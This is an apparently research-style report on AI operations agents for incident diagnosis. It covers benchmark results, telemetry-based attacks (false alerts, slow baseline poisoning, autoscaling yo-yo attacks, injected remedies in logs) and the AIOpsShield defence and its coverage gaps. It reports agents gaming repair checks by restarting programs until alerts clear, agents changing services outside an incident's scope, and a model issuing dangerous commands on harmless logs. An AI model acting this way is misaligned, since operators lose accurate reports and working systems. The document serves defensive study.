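A single fault can also set off many alerts. When a database slows down, the backend waits for it, the gateway waits for the backend, and customers see errors from the gateway. The gateway often produces the loudest alert even though it was the last to fail. Edge Delta's *Blast Radius Bench* contains 17 such incidents, and a simple rule that identifies the loudest service as the cause gets all 17 wrong. Edge Delta chose the incidents to be difficult, so this result does not show how often the rule fails in practice. In some of the incidents, unrelated services fail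 together because they run on the same machine, and a map of which service calls which does not show that connection.

Alerts from different faults can also overlap. Tian and colleagues ran three test applications with several faults active at once and found that 39%, 47% and 76% of the alerts in each could have come from more than one fault.

### How well agents find the cause

OpenRCA is a benchmark built from the telemetry of three business systems, called Market, Telecom and Bank. The agent receives a half-hour period known to contain a failure, along with roughly 2 GB of telemetry. Depending on the question, it must name the failed component, the reason, the start time to within a minute, or some combination of these.

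*How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (Gopal and Krishnan, 2026) reports that the strongest published system solved 34% to 47% of cases, depending on the dataset. Without its file of rules about the faults in these particular businesses, its scores fell to between 10% and 16%. For comparison, LLM Stats' *OpenRCA*, a page that collects benchmark results, lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 34.9%.

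Gopal and Krishnan then tested whether local knowledge or a better procedure would help more. Their agent ran on GPT-5.2 and always received the same list of anomalies. They had a model study its earlier failures on one Market deployment, with the right answers available, and write rules for telling the faults apart. On a second deployment of the same system, these rules raised the share of cases solved from 14.1% to 35.9%. Rules that a model wrote from only the names of the faults and metrics raised it to 19.2%, so most of the gain came from seeing past incidents. To use this method, an operator would need a record of past incidents with known causes.

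The procedure, by contrast, may have hurt the agent's performance. It told the agent to group the anomalies, choose among them and check its choice. When Gopal and Krishnan removed the procedure and gave the agent no rules, it solved 22 cases instead of 11. Much of the harm seems to have come from one instruction, to prefer the anomaly that started first. These differences are only suggestive, because they were not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. But they fit what the researchers saw in OpenRCA's own agent, which often left files unread and tended to choose the first anomaly it found.

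IBM's ITBench covers faults in Kubernetes, a widely used system for running applications across many machines. Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA* (2026) describes a version with 59 incidents in which the agent must list every component responsible. The agent scores zero if it misses any, and otherwise its score is the share of listed components that were responsible, so listing one wrong component alongside a single true cause scores 50%. Claude Opus 4.7 led with 47% in May 2026. On the firm's current leaderboard, *ITBench-AA Benchmark*, GPT-5.6 Sol leads with 56.2%, followed by Step 5 Preview (55.6%) and Gemini 3.8 Flash (52.5%).

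More investigation did not always produce better answers. In the May results, GPT-5.5 took an average of 31 turns and scored 46%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview took 83 turns and scored 30%. Artificial Analysis found that models that investigated too long tended to list symptoms among the causes. This resembles the base-rate problem on a small scale, since an agent that examines more components has more chances to find something odd that doesn't matter.

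Edge Delta's two tests, last updated in October 2026, show that an agent's accuracy depends heavily on what it is asked. In *RCA Bench*, the agent must name the code change that caused an incident, or answer that no code change did. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon were each right in all 108 of their trials, including incidents with faulty clocks, 1% trace sampling and releases that looked like the cause but weren't. Weaker models often blamed a change that hadn't caused the incident. When the cause wasn't a code change, but something like an expired certificate or a cloud outage, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was right only 25% of the time.

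*Blast Radius Bench* requires the agent to identify where a failure started and how it spread. The same two models passed only 65% of trials. GPT-6 Astra failed six incidents in all three attempts and passed the other 11 in all three, so rerunning it and checking whether the answers agreed would not have revealed its mistakes. The results come from only 17 incidents, and the differences between the top models are well within the margin of error.

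An agent can give a correct answer without understanding the evidence. According to *DataTrace* (2026), *OpenRCA 2.0*, a newer version of the OpenRCA benchmark that also scores the agent's reasoning, found that many correct answers were not properly grounded in the telemetry. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (Riddell, Riddell and colleagues, 2026) tested six open models on OpenRCA and another dataset and sorted their mistakes into 16 types of reasoning failure. Some of these types predicted whether the final answer would be right.

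Average scores can also mislead a particular operator. *Pooled Leaderboards Hide System-Specific Winners* (Hu, Liu and Fu, 2026) examined three families of root-cause benchmarks covering 11 subsystems and found that a combined ranking can hide which method works best on each subsystem. Gopal and Krishnan's results suggest that this is partly because what an agent needs to know differs from system to system.

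### What happens when researchers add noise

Most of these benchmarks give the agent a recorded incident. In *SREGym*, Clark, Su and colleagues (2026) instead gave agents a running system with 90 problems to diagnose and repair. They ran each problem three times without noise and three times with it, where noise means small disturbances unrelated to the main fault, such as a restarted process or a few lost network packets. In the noisy runs, the software introduced two disturbances every five minutes, and each lasted two minutes.

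| Agent and model | Correct diagnosis, quiet | Correct diagnosis, noisy | Successful repair, quiet | Successful repair, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6% | 62.6% | 75.6% | 76.3% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 70.0% | 59.3% | 63.7% | 61.9% |
| Stratus, Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5% | 51.5% | 78.5% | 61.1% |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% | 38.1% | 40.4% | 41.9% |

Noise made diagnosis worse for all four agents, by about ten percentage points for three of them. Clark and colleagues read the agents' records and found that every agent treated the first plausible anomaly as the fault it was looking for. In several cases, an agent found evidence of the real fault but dismissed it because it was unrelated to the disturbance the agent was already pursuing. The same habit would make a planted remedy more effective, because the remedy offers a plausible explanation early in the investigation.

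Of the 90 problems, 34 came from AIOpsLab and ITBench. On these, Claude Code's rate of correct diagnosis fell from 74.5% in a quiet system to 66.7% in a noisy one, and Codex's fell from 76.5% to 66.7%. On 13 new problems, which included disk faults and failures with several interacting causes, no agent diagnosed more than 38.5% correctly in a quiet system. Claude Code improved to 51.3% with noise, probably by chance, given so few problems.

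Agents can miss a cause that lies outside the application. Clark and colleagues made a machine's disk return occasional read errors, then ran Stratus and Claude Code three times each. Both agents blamed the application's error handling, and neither proposed checking the disk in any run.

These models are no longer the newest, and Devin Oncall's perfect score on SREGym-Lite suggests that agents have improved. But both SREGym-Lite and the full *SREGym* always contain a real fault. The other benchmarks also start from real failures, and OpenRCA gives the agent the half-hour to search. Accuracy on these tests does not measure how often an agent would correctly conclude that nothing is wrong. *RCA Bench* comes closest to measuring this because it includes incidents that no code change caused, but something has still gone wrong in those incidents.

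### What a wrong diagnosis costs

Agents sometimes fix a fault they have misdiagnosed. In *SREGym*, agents fixed the fault after a correct diagnosis in 68% to 89% of cases, depending on the agent and the noise. After a wrong diagnosis, they still fixed it in 22% to 62% of cases. Some recognised a symptom and applied a common remedy, and others saw that the problem persisted and tried something else.

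But each failed attempt is a change to a running system. In the quiet runs, Stratus with Sonnet 4.6 averaged 1.88 repair attempts after a correct diagnosis and 3.82 after a wrong one. In a test, failed attempts only waste time, but in production an unnecessary restart can interrupt customers' requests, and a wrong setting may cause another incident.

An alert can also clear while the defect remains. Clark and colleagues report that an agent could pass eight of ITBench's 18 repair problems this way, by repeatedly restarting programs until the alert cleared. An operator who judged the agent by how quickly alerts cleared would reward these restarts.

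Tian and colleagues measured the effect on users more directly. In *SRE-Marathon*, about 60 faults occurred in a running application within an hour, with around six active at a time. The agent received a growing list of alerts that were not grouped into incidents, and could inspect and change the system every two minutes. Credit for each fault was split equally between linking it to the right alerts, finding its cause and repairing it.

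The best of ten methods scored 41.3 out of 100. It combined a fixed program for grouping alerts with a single call to Kimi K2.5 at each step, and it located 49% of the causes. A set of fixed rules with no language model came second with 33.5. No method repaired more than 2.4% of the faults in time, partly because the test removed each fault after four to twelve minutes and finding a fault usually took several of those minutes.

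Tian and colleagues also compared the number of failed and slow requests under each method with the number in a run where nobody intervened. Four of the nine methods that used Kimi K2.5 clearly made the service worse, by 24% to 50%. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the same four improved it by 6% to 23%. The fixed rules made it 11% worse, so methods without a language model can do harm too. Each figure averages runs on only three applications, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

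Some of the agents' changes were outside the services that the incident could have affected. For one simple agent, the share was 22% when it ran on Kimi K2.5 and 35% when it ran on GPT-5.6 Luna. Both models are cheaper than the leading ones, and six simultaneous faults are far more than a typical team faces, so the results show what can happen in difficult conditions rather than what usually happens.

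False alarms multiply these problems because there are so many of them. At the company with 1,440 false alarms and 20 real incidents a day, an agent that recognised every real incident and correctly dismissed 99% of the false alarms would raise precision from 1.4% to about 58%. This would help the engineers greatly, but the agent would still treat about 14 healthy services a day as broken. If it only writes reports, these mistakes waste some of an engineer's time, but if it can restart services or change settings, it will alter systems that were working. The risk is greater with a model like Llama 3.3 70B, which often issued dangerous commands on *LogJack*'s harmless logs.

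## Can false measurements mislead an agent without any words?

An outsider can deliberately cause false alarms with requests that contain no sentence for a model to read. The resulting telemetry is accurate, so removing outsiders' text from it doesn't prevent the alarms. A filter can replace the path in each log line with a placeholder, but the line still records a failure and the error count stays the same.

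### Setting off an alert

The alert in the AIOpsDoom study fired at just over 100 web errors in a minute, which an attacker can cause by sending fewer than two bad requests a second.

Pasquini and colleagues did not test errors without planted text, but their runs with standard injection phrasings come close to such a test. When the agent ignored the text, as it did in 42.9% of those runs, it typically proposed a fix for the errors the fuzzer had caused, although the application was healthy. The study counts these runs as failed attacks, but an attacker who only wanted to cause disruption might consider them successes. The paper does not report what the agents did about the errors after its filter, AIOpsShield, had replaced the text.

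In most of the other runs, the agent correctly blamed a bot or an attacker. But it may have recognized the attack from the crude injection phrases, which a flood of meaningless requests would not contain.

An attacker who can't plant text has much less control over the result. A planted remedy can name a particular package to install, but a burst of errors only determines when the agent starts and which symptom it sees, so the attacker has to guess what the agent will do next.

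### Hiding a real event

An attacker can also use false alarms to distract from a real intrusion. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) describes a "red herring" attack, in which someone sends junk data until the false alarms drive the operator to switch the detector off.

The attack can work even if the detector stays on. Suppose an agent can investigate 30 alerts an hour, and an attacker sets off 299 false alerts at the same time as one real one. If the agent takes them in random order, it has a 10% chance of reaching the real alert in the first hour, and the average wait is about five hours. Grouping similar alerts shortens the queue, but if the real alert is grouped with the false ones, the agent may dismiss it with them.

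A single well-placed decoy might be enough to mislead an agent, because agents often settle on the first anomaly they find, as Gopal and Krishnan and *SREGym* both report. The disturbances in *SREGym* were random, but an attacker could choose one that looked like a plausible cause and time it to come first. However, an outsider usually can't restart a process or drop network packets directly.

### Shifting a baseline slowly

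A detector that learns what is normal from recent data can also learn from an attacker's data. Suppose a detector tracks requests per second with a moving average, which it updates after every reading:

new average = 0.9 × old average + 0.1 × reading

The average starts at 100, and the detector raises an alarm if a reading is more than 30 above the current average. A sudden jump to 175 would set it off. The attacker instead sends just enough traffic to keep each reading 25 above the average. No reading triggers the alarm, and each one raises the average by 0.1 × 25 = 2.5.

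| Attack readings so far | Average | Alarm above | Attacker's next reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 130 | 125 |
| 10 | 125 | 155 | 150 |
| 20 | 150 | 180 | 175 |

After 20 steps, the detector does not flag a reading of 175. An agent that waits for an alert never starts, and one that checks the detector on a schedule finds nothing wrong.

The attacker has to keep adding traffic to sustain this effect. If ordinary traffic stays at 100 requests a second, the attacker must add 25 at first and 75 by the end. The effect also fades once the extra traffic stops, since 20 ordinary readings would bring the average back down to about 106. If the detector also raised alarms for unusually low readings, it would raise one when the attacker stopped.

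Kloft and Laskov analysed this kind of attack mathematically. Their detector flags any new data point that is too far from the mean of past points, and one version uses the same update rule as the example. They assume the attacker knows the detector's exact state and can add data but not alter existing data. Against a detector with a fixed-length memory, the number of points the attacker needs grows only in proportion to the shift in the mean.

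A detector that averages all its past readings is much harder to shift, because each new reading counts for less. If the detector in the example had already averaged 1,000 readings, raising the average to 150 in the same way would take about 6,400 more, and raising it to 200 would take about 54,000. But it would also adapt very slowly to legitimate growth.

Kloft and Laskov also prove that the attacker's gain has an upper limit if the attacker controls only a fixed share of the data. Suppose the readings in the example are the lengths of individual requests, and half of them come from ordinary users and equal 100. Those requests pull the average down while the attacker's push it up, and it settles at about 125. The alarm threshold is then 155, so a request of length 175 is still caught. To get it through, the attacker would have to send about 64% of all requests. Experiments on real web traffic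 and recorded attacks confirmed these limits. However, limiting the attacker's share gives less protection to a metric such as total traffic, because the attacker can influence every reading.

Neural detectors can be vulnerable too. *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors* (Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022) examines attacks on industrial plants, such as reporting a low water level in a full tank so that it overflows. Operators regularly retrain these detectors on recent sensor data, and the study assumed that they use only data that raised no alert. The attacker therefore changed the false readings gradually, until the retrained detector accepted the planned attack as normal. The method worked on synthetic data and on data from a physical test plant. The study also tried it on a simulated chemical process that reacted to the false readings.

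Unlike a website visitor, this attacker controls one or more sensors and has full knowledge of the model. Even so, *Can't Boil This Frog* (2020), an earlier study of the same kind of detector, found that larger attacks could not be prepared without setting off an alert, either on the false data or on clean data used as a check.

### Provoking a harmful response

In some systems, a fixed rule determines the response, so an attacker can predict it. Cloud services often use automatic scaling, which starts more machines when the load rises and shuts them down when it falls. In a yo-yo attack, the attacker sends a burst of traffic, waits for the new machines to start, pauses until they shut down, and repeats.

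Ben David and Bremler-Barr (2021), in *Kubernetes Autoscaling*, tried this on a simple web server in Google's cloud. They added 20 times the normal load for ten minutes, paused for 20 minutes and repeated the cycle. The system grew from four machines to 32. It started a new machine in about two minutes, but after a burst it waited five minutes before removing copies of the program and another ten before removing idle machines. During that wait, the owner was paying for unused machines.

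A constant flood of the same strength did more total damage than the yo-yo attack, scoring 7 against 5 on the researchers' measure of extra machines. But the yo-yo attack needed only a third of the traffic, so it did about twice as much damage per request. It also slowed the service more, because each burst arrived before the new machines were ready.

*Exploiting Kubernetes Autoscaling for Economic Denial of Sustainability* (Chamberlain, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) studied less regular attacks on a test shop. With some workloads and billing methods, an attack that quadrupled traffic made the system 3.6 times less efficient.

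Neither study used a language model. An operations agent that can add machines or block addresses could be provoked in a similar way, although its choices are harder to predict than those of a fixed rule. It could do harm even after a correct diagnosis. If an attacker sends bad requests through a proxy that many customers share, an agent that blocks the proxy's address will also lock out those customers.

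### Deceiving learned defenders

Some researchers have used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards over many attempts, to train agents to defend networks. In *Network Environment Design for Autonomous Cyberdefense*, Molina-Markham, Miniter and colleagues (2021) tested a defender on a simulated network of ten machines. The defender received counts of events such as logins, file transfers and failed requests, and it could isolate a machine or move it to a decoy network. It received the highest reward for trapping the attacker in the decoy network, a lower reward for isolating the attacker's machine, and a penalty for disrupting innocent machines.

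When the attacker behaved as expected, the best version of the defender learned to let the attacker steal fake data from the decoy network. The researchers then let the attacker add actions that looked like ordinary use, such as copying files between machines. The defender failed to learn a suitable policy with the same learning method and settings, and the attacker stole the real data most of the time, though the paper gives no exact rate.

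The counts the defender saw were accurate, because the attacker did perform the extra actions. Molina-Markham and colleagues consider this kind of attack more realistic than directly altering the defender's data, which encryption and similar measures can protect.

*Steerability of Autonomous Cyber-Defense Agents by Meta-Attackers* (Burbano et al., 2025) analysed how an attacker who has partly compromised a defence agent could steer it. Both studies assume an attacker who is already inside. In the first, the attacker runs remote-control software on machines in the network. According to Pasquini and colleagues, the attacker in the second can create or change logs and alerts at will. The studies therefore provide little evidence about what an ordinary visitor could do.

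The result on the ten-machine network also depends on deceiving the defender while it is learning. Most operations agents use a language model whose training is already finished, so the attack does not directly apply to them. It might apply to agents that keep notes on past incidents, because a manufactured incident could leave a false lesson in the notes.

### Few tests on language-model agents

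No published experiment seems to have measured how often a language-model operations agent acts on deliberately falsified metrics or traces that contain no planted text. There is much less evidence on this than on planted text, for which several studies report success rates for particular models.

The closest work, *TraceBench* (Bendinelli, Dox and Holz, 2026), tests how agents reason about measurements that nobody has tampered with. Four agents received measurements from simulated mechanical systems and had to determine whether a property of the system had changed during the run and, if so, which one. The test includes the possibility that nothing changed, which most root-cause benchmarks leave out.

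*TelemetrySuffBench* (2026) tests whether agents recognise that telemetry can be insufficient. It includes pairs of traces that look identical to the model but have different causes, so the only justified answer is that the evidence does not show which cause is right. Likewise, if an attacker's failed requests look exactly like those from a broken link, an agent that always names a single cause will sometimes be wrong, however well it reasons.

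*LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) describes a hypothetical attack on a coding agent that chooses software libraries by how often they have worked. An attacker sends false reports that a safe library failed and a malicious one succeeded, so the agent starts recommending the malicious one. The attack was not tested in an experiment, but it is plausible wherever outsiders can submit reports, as they can with a public ingestion key. The paper suggests checking whether one customer or key accounts for a disproportionate share of the results, such as 90% of a tool's failures, though an attacker with many keys could avoid this check.

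### Cost, visibility and limits

Attacks that depend on volume are often expensive and easy to see. A yo-yo attack of the strength tested on Google's cloud would need 20,000 requests a second against a service that normally handles 1,000. Chamberlain and colleagues point out that its regular cycles are also easy to detect. Ben David and Bremler-Barr built a classifier that was about 94% accurate, although they had only 21 examples of attacks, none from a real company's system. The classifier needed at least three full cycles, which would have taken an hour and a half in their main experiment.

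Chamberlain and colleagues found that, beyond some point, extra attack traffic did less damage per request, and that an attacker had little reason to target a system with plenty of spare capacity if the cloud provider imposed no minimum charge for each new machine. An operator can limit the bill by capping the number of machines, but the service may then slow down under the extra load.

Rate limits, which restrict how many requests each address can send, are less effective against false alerts because triggering one takes so little traffic. With a limit of 20 requests a minute per address, an attacker could exceed 100 errors a minute with six addresses. Operators of busy sites can make this harder by basing the alert on the share of requests that fail. If a site handles 1,000 successful requests a second and the threshold is 5%, the attacker needs about 53 failures a second instead of two.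 On a site with ten requests a second, however, about one failure every two seconds would be enough.

A capped baseline is a simple defence against slow shifts. If the operator in the worked example requires approval before the average can rise above 120, the attacker reaches the cap after eight steps. The alarm threshold then stays at 150, and a reading of 175 sets off the alarm. Real growth will also reach the cap eventually, and somebody has to decide whether to raise it. If the operator leaves that decision to an agent that sees only the same traffic figures, the agent may mistake the attacker's traffic for growth.

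## Can untrusted text be removed before the agent reads it?

A tool can replace all the text an outsider could have written, whether hostile or harmless, so that it doesn't have to judge from the wording which text was planted. Pasquini and colleagues built AIOpsShield to do this, and none of their attacks succeeded when they reran them against it. The result depends on finding all the text outsiders can write, and the method is only useful if agents can work without that text.

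### Finding the tainted fields with a marker

The operator sets up AIOpsShield before deploying the agent. First, the AIOpsDoom crawler lists the places where an outsider can enter data, and the operator can add any it missed. The fuzzer then sends its usual malformed requests, but with a harmless marker string in place of a planted remedy.

Next, AIOpsShield fetches the application's logs, metrics and traces and searches them for the marker, including copies with different capitalisation and copies in Base64, a common way of encoding data as text. Any field that contains the marker is tainted. This is a form of taint analysis, which tracks where outside data goes in a system.

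AIOpsShield then derives a template for each tainted record, separating the fixed wording from the parts that vary. Ordinary software can do this for strictly structured records such as JSON. For looser log lines, a language model writes a regular expression (a formal search pattern) and labels each varying part, for example as a timestamp or a username. AIOpsShield then flags the part that contained the marker as untrusted.

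A pattern based on a marker made only of letters might match only letters, so an attacker could evade it by adding punctuation. Pasquini and colleagues therefore replace the marker with five random strings of printable characters and require one pattern that matches all five. Software tests the pattern and sends any errors to the model until the pattern works. This phase includes no text from outsiders, so an attacker cannot use such text to manipulate the model that writes the patterns.

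Once the agent is running, AIOpsShield checks everything the agent's tools return. When a record matches a template, AIOpsShield replaces the content of the untrusted field with a label and a number. The original record stays in the telemetry store, where engineers can still read it.

### One log line, before and after

In simplified form, SocialNet's warning about a user who does not exist changes as follows:

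```
Raw:       08:51:02 <warning> ServiceException, User: OUTSIDER'S TEXT is not registered
Template:  TIME <warning> EXCEPTION, User: USERNAME (untrusted) is not registered
Cleaned:   08:51:02 <warning> ServiceException, User: User#12 is not registered
```

The agent can still see when the request failed and why. If the outsider planted a false cause and a harmful fix in the text, both are gone. The attacker cannot influence the wording of the new name, because "User" comes from the template and AIOpsShield assigns the number.

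AIOpsShield always gives the same value the same name, so the agent can still count how often a value appears and follow it from one record to another. For example, 500 failed logins for User#12 suggest that someone is guessing one person's password, while one failed login for each of 500 users may mean that the login service is broken. But the agent can't tell when two usernames are similar, because even usernames that differ by one letter get unrelated names.

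Diagnosis can depend heavily on matching identifiers. In *Where the Evidence Lives*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) put faults into simulated data workflows, such as a filter that selected the wrong customer's records, and gave a rule-based repair program different versions of the trace. With the full trace, the final output was correct in all 210 faulty runs. It was correct in only 140 when they replaced identifiers with uniform placeholders, but in all 210 when they used consistent pseudonyms. Pseudonyms were enough because the program only had to detect that two identifiers differed to notice the wrong customer's records. The study was about protecting customers' privacy, and the repair program was not a language model, but the same reasoning applies to an operations agent.

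Other researchers use stable names for privacy too. *Proteus* (2026), a logging framework for devices, replaces personal details with hashes, scrambled codes that stay the same for the same input. *An Empirical Study of Observability Limits in Advanced Software Supply Chain Attacks* (2026) describes a similar method that keeps each pseudonym the same across different kinds of security log.

### The assumptions and the rerun

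AIOpsShield assumes that the operator can list in advance every type of record the application can produce, that the records have enough structure for software to find where the outsider's text begins and ends, and that diagnosis rarely needs that text. Pasquini and colleagues contrast diagnosis with answering questions about web pages, where an assistant would be useless without the text of the pages.

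Setup produced 84 templates for SocialNet, 12 for HotelReservation and 132 for AstronomyShop. In the rerun, AIOpsShield replaced every planted remedy before the agent could read it, and the attack success rate fell from 90% to zero.

However, the rerun was an easy test in one respect, because the setup phase and the attack use the same crawler and fuzzer. If the fuzzer cannot reach a field, AIOpsShield doesn't learn about it, but the attack doesn't use it either. The zero therefore shows that replacement works on the fields AIOpsShield knows about, but gives little information about how many fields AIOpsShield misses.

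Pasquini and colleagues became more cautious about AIOpsShield between versions of their paper. In the 2025 preprint, they wrote that it "would prevent" outsiders' text from appearing in the telemetry. In the version published in 2026, they changed this to "would potentially prevent". They added that the generated patterns might not be correct for every input, and suggested that a person check them. For the three test applications, that could mean checking up to 228 templates.

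### Does the agent lose anything it needs?

To test whether removal makes the agent less useful, Pasquini and colleagues repeated the 12 AIOpsLab tasks with ordinary faults, with AIOpsShield in place. The agent succeeded in 17 of 36 runs, compared with 18 of 36 without it, a loss they concluded is negligible. The results look less reassuring when grouped by what the agent had to do in each task.

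| Task | Successes without AIOpsShield | Successes with AIOpsShield |
|---|---|---|
| Detect that there is a fault | 8 of 9 | 7 of 9 |
| Locate the fault | 6 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Explain the cause | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| Repair the fault | 4 of 9 | 4 of 9 |

The agent never explained the cause correctly, with or without AIOpsShield, so the experiment cannot show whether removing text makes explanations worse. In total, five of the 12 tasks failed in every run under both conditions. The other seven could have shown a drop in performance, but together they had only 21 runs per condition.

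The tasks also cover only two kinds of fault, although AIOpsLab has more than forty scenarios. One is a wrong port number in a Kubernetes service, and the other is an account missing from the application's database. The operator's configuration causes both, and nothing a visitor types is relevant to either. The experiment therefore shows that AIOpsShield does little harm when the agent doesn't need the removed text, but not that agents rarely need it.

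Engineers use the variable parts of logs. In *Did We Miss Something Important?*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2023) sorted 2,188 variables from 16 sets of logs into ten categories, then surveyed 22 practitioners at Microsoft. Between 86% and 91% said that object names, identifiers and locations (such as file paths and web addresses) were usually or sometimes important. Outsiders often choose values of these kinds. But the survey covered all such values, including the many that only the operator's software can write, which AIOpsShield leaves unchanged. AIOpsShield also keeps status codes and durations unless an outsider can write them.

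### When the input is the cause

Suppose a new release of a shop's search service crashes whenever a query contains an apostrophe. The raw logs show failures for "O'Brien" and "children's shoes" and successes for "Smith" and "boots". An engineer would probably see the pattern within a minute.

After cleaning, the agent sees that Query#41 and Query#42 failed while Query#43 and Query#44 succeeded. If customers repeat their searches, the agent can tell from the stable names that the same queries fail every time, which suggests that the input matters. But it can't tell what the failing queries have in common. It may correctly blame the release and roll it back, which would end the incident without identifying the bug. If the bug had been there for years and a customer had only now typed an apostrophe, a rollback wouldn't help.

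Trusted software could instead describe the hidden text without revealing its words. For example, it might report that Query#41 has seven characters and contains an apostrophe. This works if someone anticipated the relevant property.

Xu and colleagues tested a similar idea, in which the software that prepared the trace reported facts such as whether the records belonged to the requested customer. Their original repair program again succeeded in all 210 faulty runs. A second program, which they wrote independently, succeeded in 39 of 42 with these facts and in all 42 with pseudonyms. In two of the three failures, the trace recorded that a file could not be read properly but left out its column separator setting.

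### When the input is the attack

A security analyst's assistant needs the text even more. If someone sends a database command in a web address, the command is the evidence of an attempted attack. After cleaning, the log shows only a failed request for Path#7, so the assistant can no longer tell the attack from a mistyped address.

Manivannan and Alharthi therefore argue that an investigation report should show the attacker's text exactly, because "suppressing evidence is its own failure". In their proposed design, software shortens the text, escapes it and marks it as data, but the model still reads it. They have not built this part.

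An operator could also have a conventional detector read the raw request and pass the agent a fixed category, such as "suspected SQL injection", along with the stable name. A human analyst could look up the original. The agent would receive reports only of the kinds of attack that the detector recognises, so it could not help find new kinds.

### How outsiders' text can slip through

AIOpsShield passes any record that matches no template on to the agent, so a single gap in the setup can let planted text through. The fuzzer leaves several gaps. It changes only the top-level fields of JSON in a request, so it never puts the marker in a nested field, such as an address inside a customer record. It also tests mainly the headers that the crawler's browser sent, but a server may log others, such as the one proxies use to report a visitor's original IP address.

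Some inputs reach the logs without passing through the web application. Machines often log the usernames that strangers try when connecting remotely. Some servers log a visitor's host name, which the owner of the network address can choose. A marker sent through the website would appear in neither place, so an operator would have to think of these inputs and add them by hand.

Other records do not yet exist during setup. An application may log a customer's full request only when its database is down, so a test on a healthy system would not produce that message. A nightly job may record a display name hours after the fuzzer submitted it. Both problems especially affect an operations agent, because it does much of its reading when something unusual has happened.

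New releases cause a more routine failure. If a programmer changes "is not registered" to "does not exist", the old template no longer matches and the username reaches the agent unchanged. An operator can rerun the setup for every release, which is practical if the process is automatic but less so if a person has to check each template.

Free-form exception messages are hard to clean because a program may combine its own explanation, a customer's input and a message from another library in one sentence, with no reliable boundary between them. Pasquini and colleagues accept that AIOpsShield may fail to clean such messages fully. The username pattern in their paper also accepts any character except a line break, so a username that contains one will not match if the application logs line breaks without escaping them.

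The agent can bypass the templates by accident. AIOpsShield checks command output as well as telemetry, but the printed template has to match a whole log line. If an agent with a shell ran a command that extracted only the usernames from a log, the output would no longer match, and the agent would read the original text.

Finally, text can reach the agent through channels that the setup never examines. Pasquini and colleagues say that AIOpsShield cannot stop an attacker who installs a malicious tool for the agent or compromises a supplier. The sender of a false Sentry report writes the whole event, so a thorough cleaner would have to remove nearly everything except the time of arrival. If another agent summarises the report first, as Seer did, the planted fix arrives in new wording that no template for the original record will match.

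### Simpler kinds of removal

An allow-list reverses AIOpsShield's rule for unknown records. The agent receives only fields the operator has approved, such as the time, service, severity and error code, and software withholds everything else. If the operator forgets an input or a new log format appears, the agent misses information instead of being exposed to planted text. This is safer, but it may hide a new error message when the agent most needs it. The software could at least report how many unrecognised records each service has produced, so that an engineer knows to inspect them.

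Xu and colleagues tested something close to an allow-list by giving a repair program a version of their trace that kept measurements, statistics and relations between records, but none of the records' contents. The program succeeded in 115 of 210 faulty runs, compared with all 210 when it had consistent pseudonyms. It still detected 115 of the 120 faults involving things such as settings and incomplete reads, so the effect of removing the contents depends heavily on the kind of fault.

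Length limits are easy to add, and Manivannan and Alharthi include them in their design. They make a detailed false explanation harder to deliver but do not reliably prevent a short one. Advice to downgrade a named database fits into about 20 characters, shorter than many real usernames and product names. An attacker could also spread a longer text over several fields.

Typed values give stronger protection in fields with a narrow format. A quantity field that accepts only digits can hold a false number but not a sentence. Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy*, apply the same kind of check to a model's output, for example by requiring a strictly formatted network address before blocking anything. The check rejects malformed addresses but doesn't establish whether a valid one belongs to an attacker or a customer.

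Another approach keeps the words and removes punctuation that could imitate the structure of a record. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested this on six models with attacks that forged extra fields in JSON data. Without the defence, 31–43% of the attacks succeeded, depending on the model. Stripping quotation marks, brackets and similar characters from untrusted fields reduced this to 0–3%. But accuracy without an attack also fell, from 81–85% to 68–72%, because web addresses and file paths need some of those characters. A planted remedy can work as an ordinary sentence, so this defence would probably leave it intact, as would the keyword filter that Pandey and Bhujang tested.

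### Attackers who know about the defence

No published test seems to have tried AIOpsShield against an attacker who knows how it works. The rerun only repeated the original attacks. An informed attacker would look for an uncovered field or for input that stops a template from matching. Rewording text in a covered field would not help, because AIOpsShield replaces good and bad wording alike, which is an advantage over a classifier.

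Pasquini and colleagues argue that an attacker is unlikely to find an input that the operator has missed, because the operator can read the source code and all the telemetry, while an outsider usually sees neither. That seems reasonable for a small application whose operator repeats the setup regularly. It is less convincing for a large company where many teams release software every day, because an attacker needs only one input that the operator has missed. If the application is open source, the attacker can also study the log messages in private.

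An operator could test coverage before an attack. After setup, a second team could use a different fuzzer to send a different marker through the system, including through nested fields, unusual headers and services other than the website. Any marker that reached the agent would reveal a gap. The team should repeat the test while deliberately breaking parts of the system, because failures produce new error messages.

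## When do several signals confirm each other?

Removing outsiders' text limits what an attacker can tell an agent, but it does not show whether a diagnosis is true. Corroboration means checking a claim against evidence that the same error or attacker could not have produced. It can protect an agent from both noise and attack if the signals are independent, since ten signals with a single cause are no stronger evidence than one.

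### How much a second signal adds

Suppose there is a 1% chance that a shop's database is failing, which makes the odds 1 to 99. Timeout errors then appear in the backend's log, and such errors are 50 times likelier when the database is failing than when it is not. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by this ratio, giving 50 to 99, so the probability of a fault is now

50 / (50 + 99) ≈ 34%.

The operator also has a program that sends the database a test query every minute, and the query has just failed. If that is 20 times likelier when the database is failing, and the two signals are independent, the odds rise to 1,000 to 99 and the probability to

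1,000 / (1,000 + 99) ≈ 91%.

We call the timeout errors and the test query independent if, once we know whether the database is failing, the errors don't help us predict whether the query will fail.

Instead of the test query, the agent might see an alert that counts the timeout errors in the log. On its own, this alert might also be 20 times more likely during a fault. But it fires whenever the errors appear, whatever caused them, so it adds no evidence once the agent has seen the log. The probability of a fault stays at 34%, and an agent that treats the alert as new evidence will be 91% confident in a diagnosis that is probably wrong.

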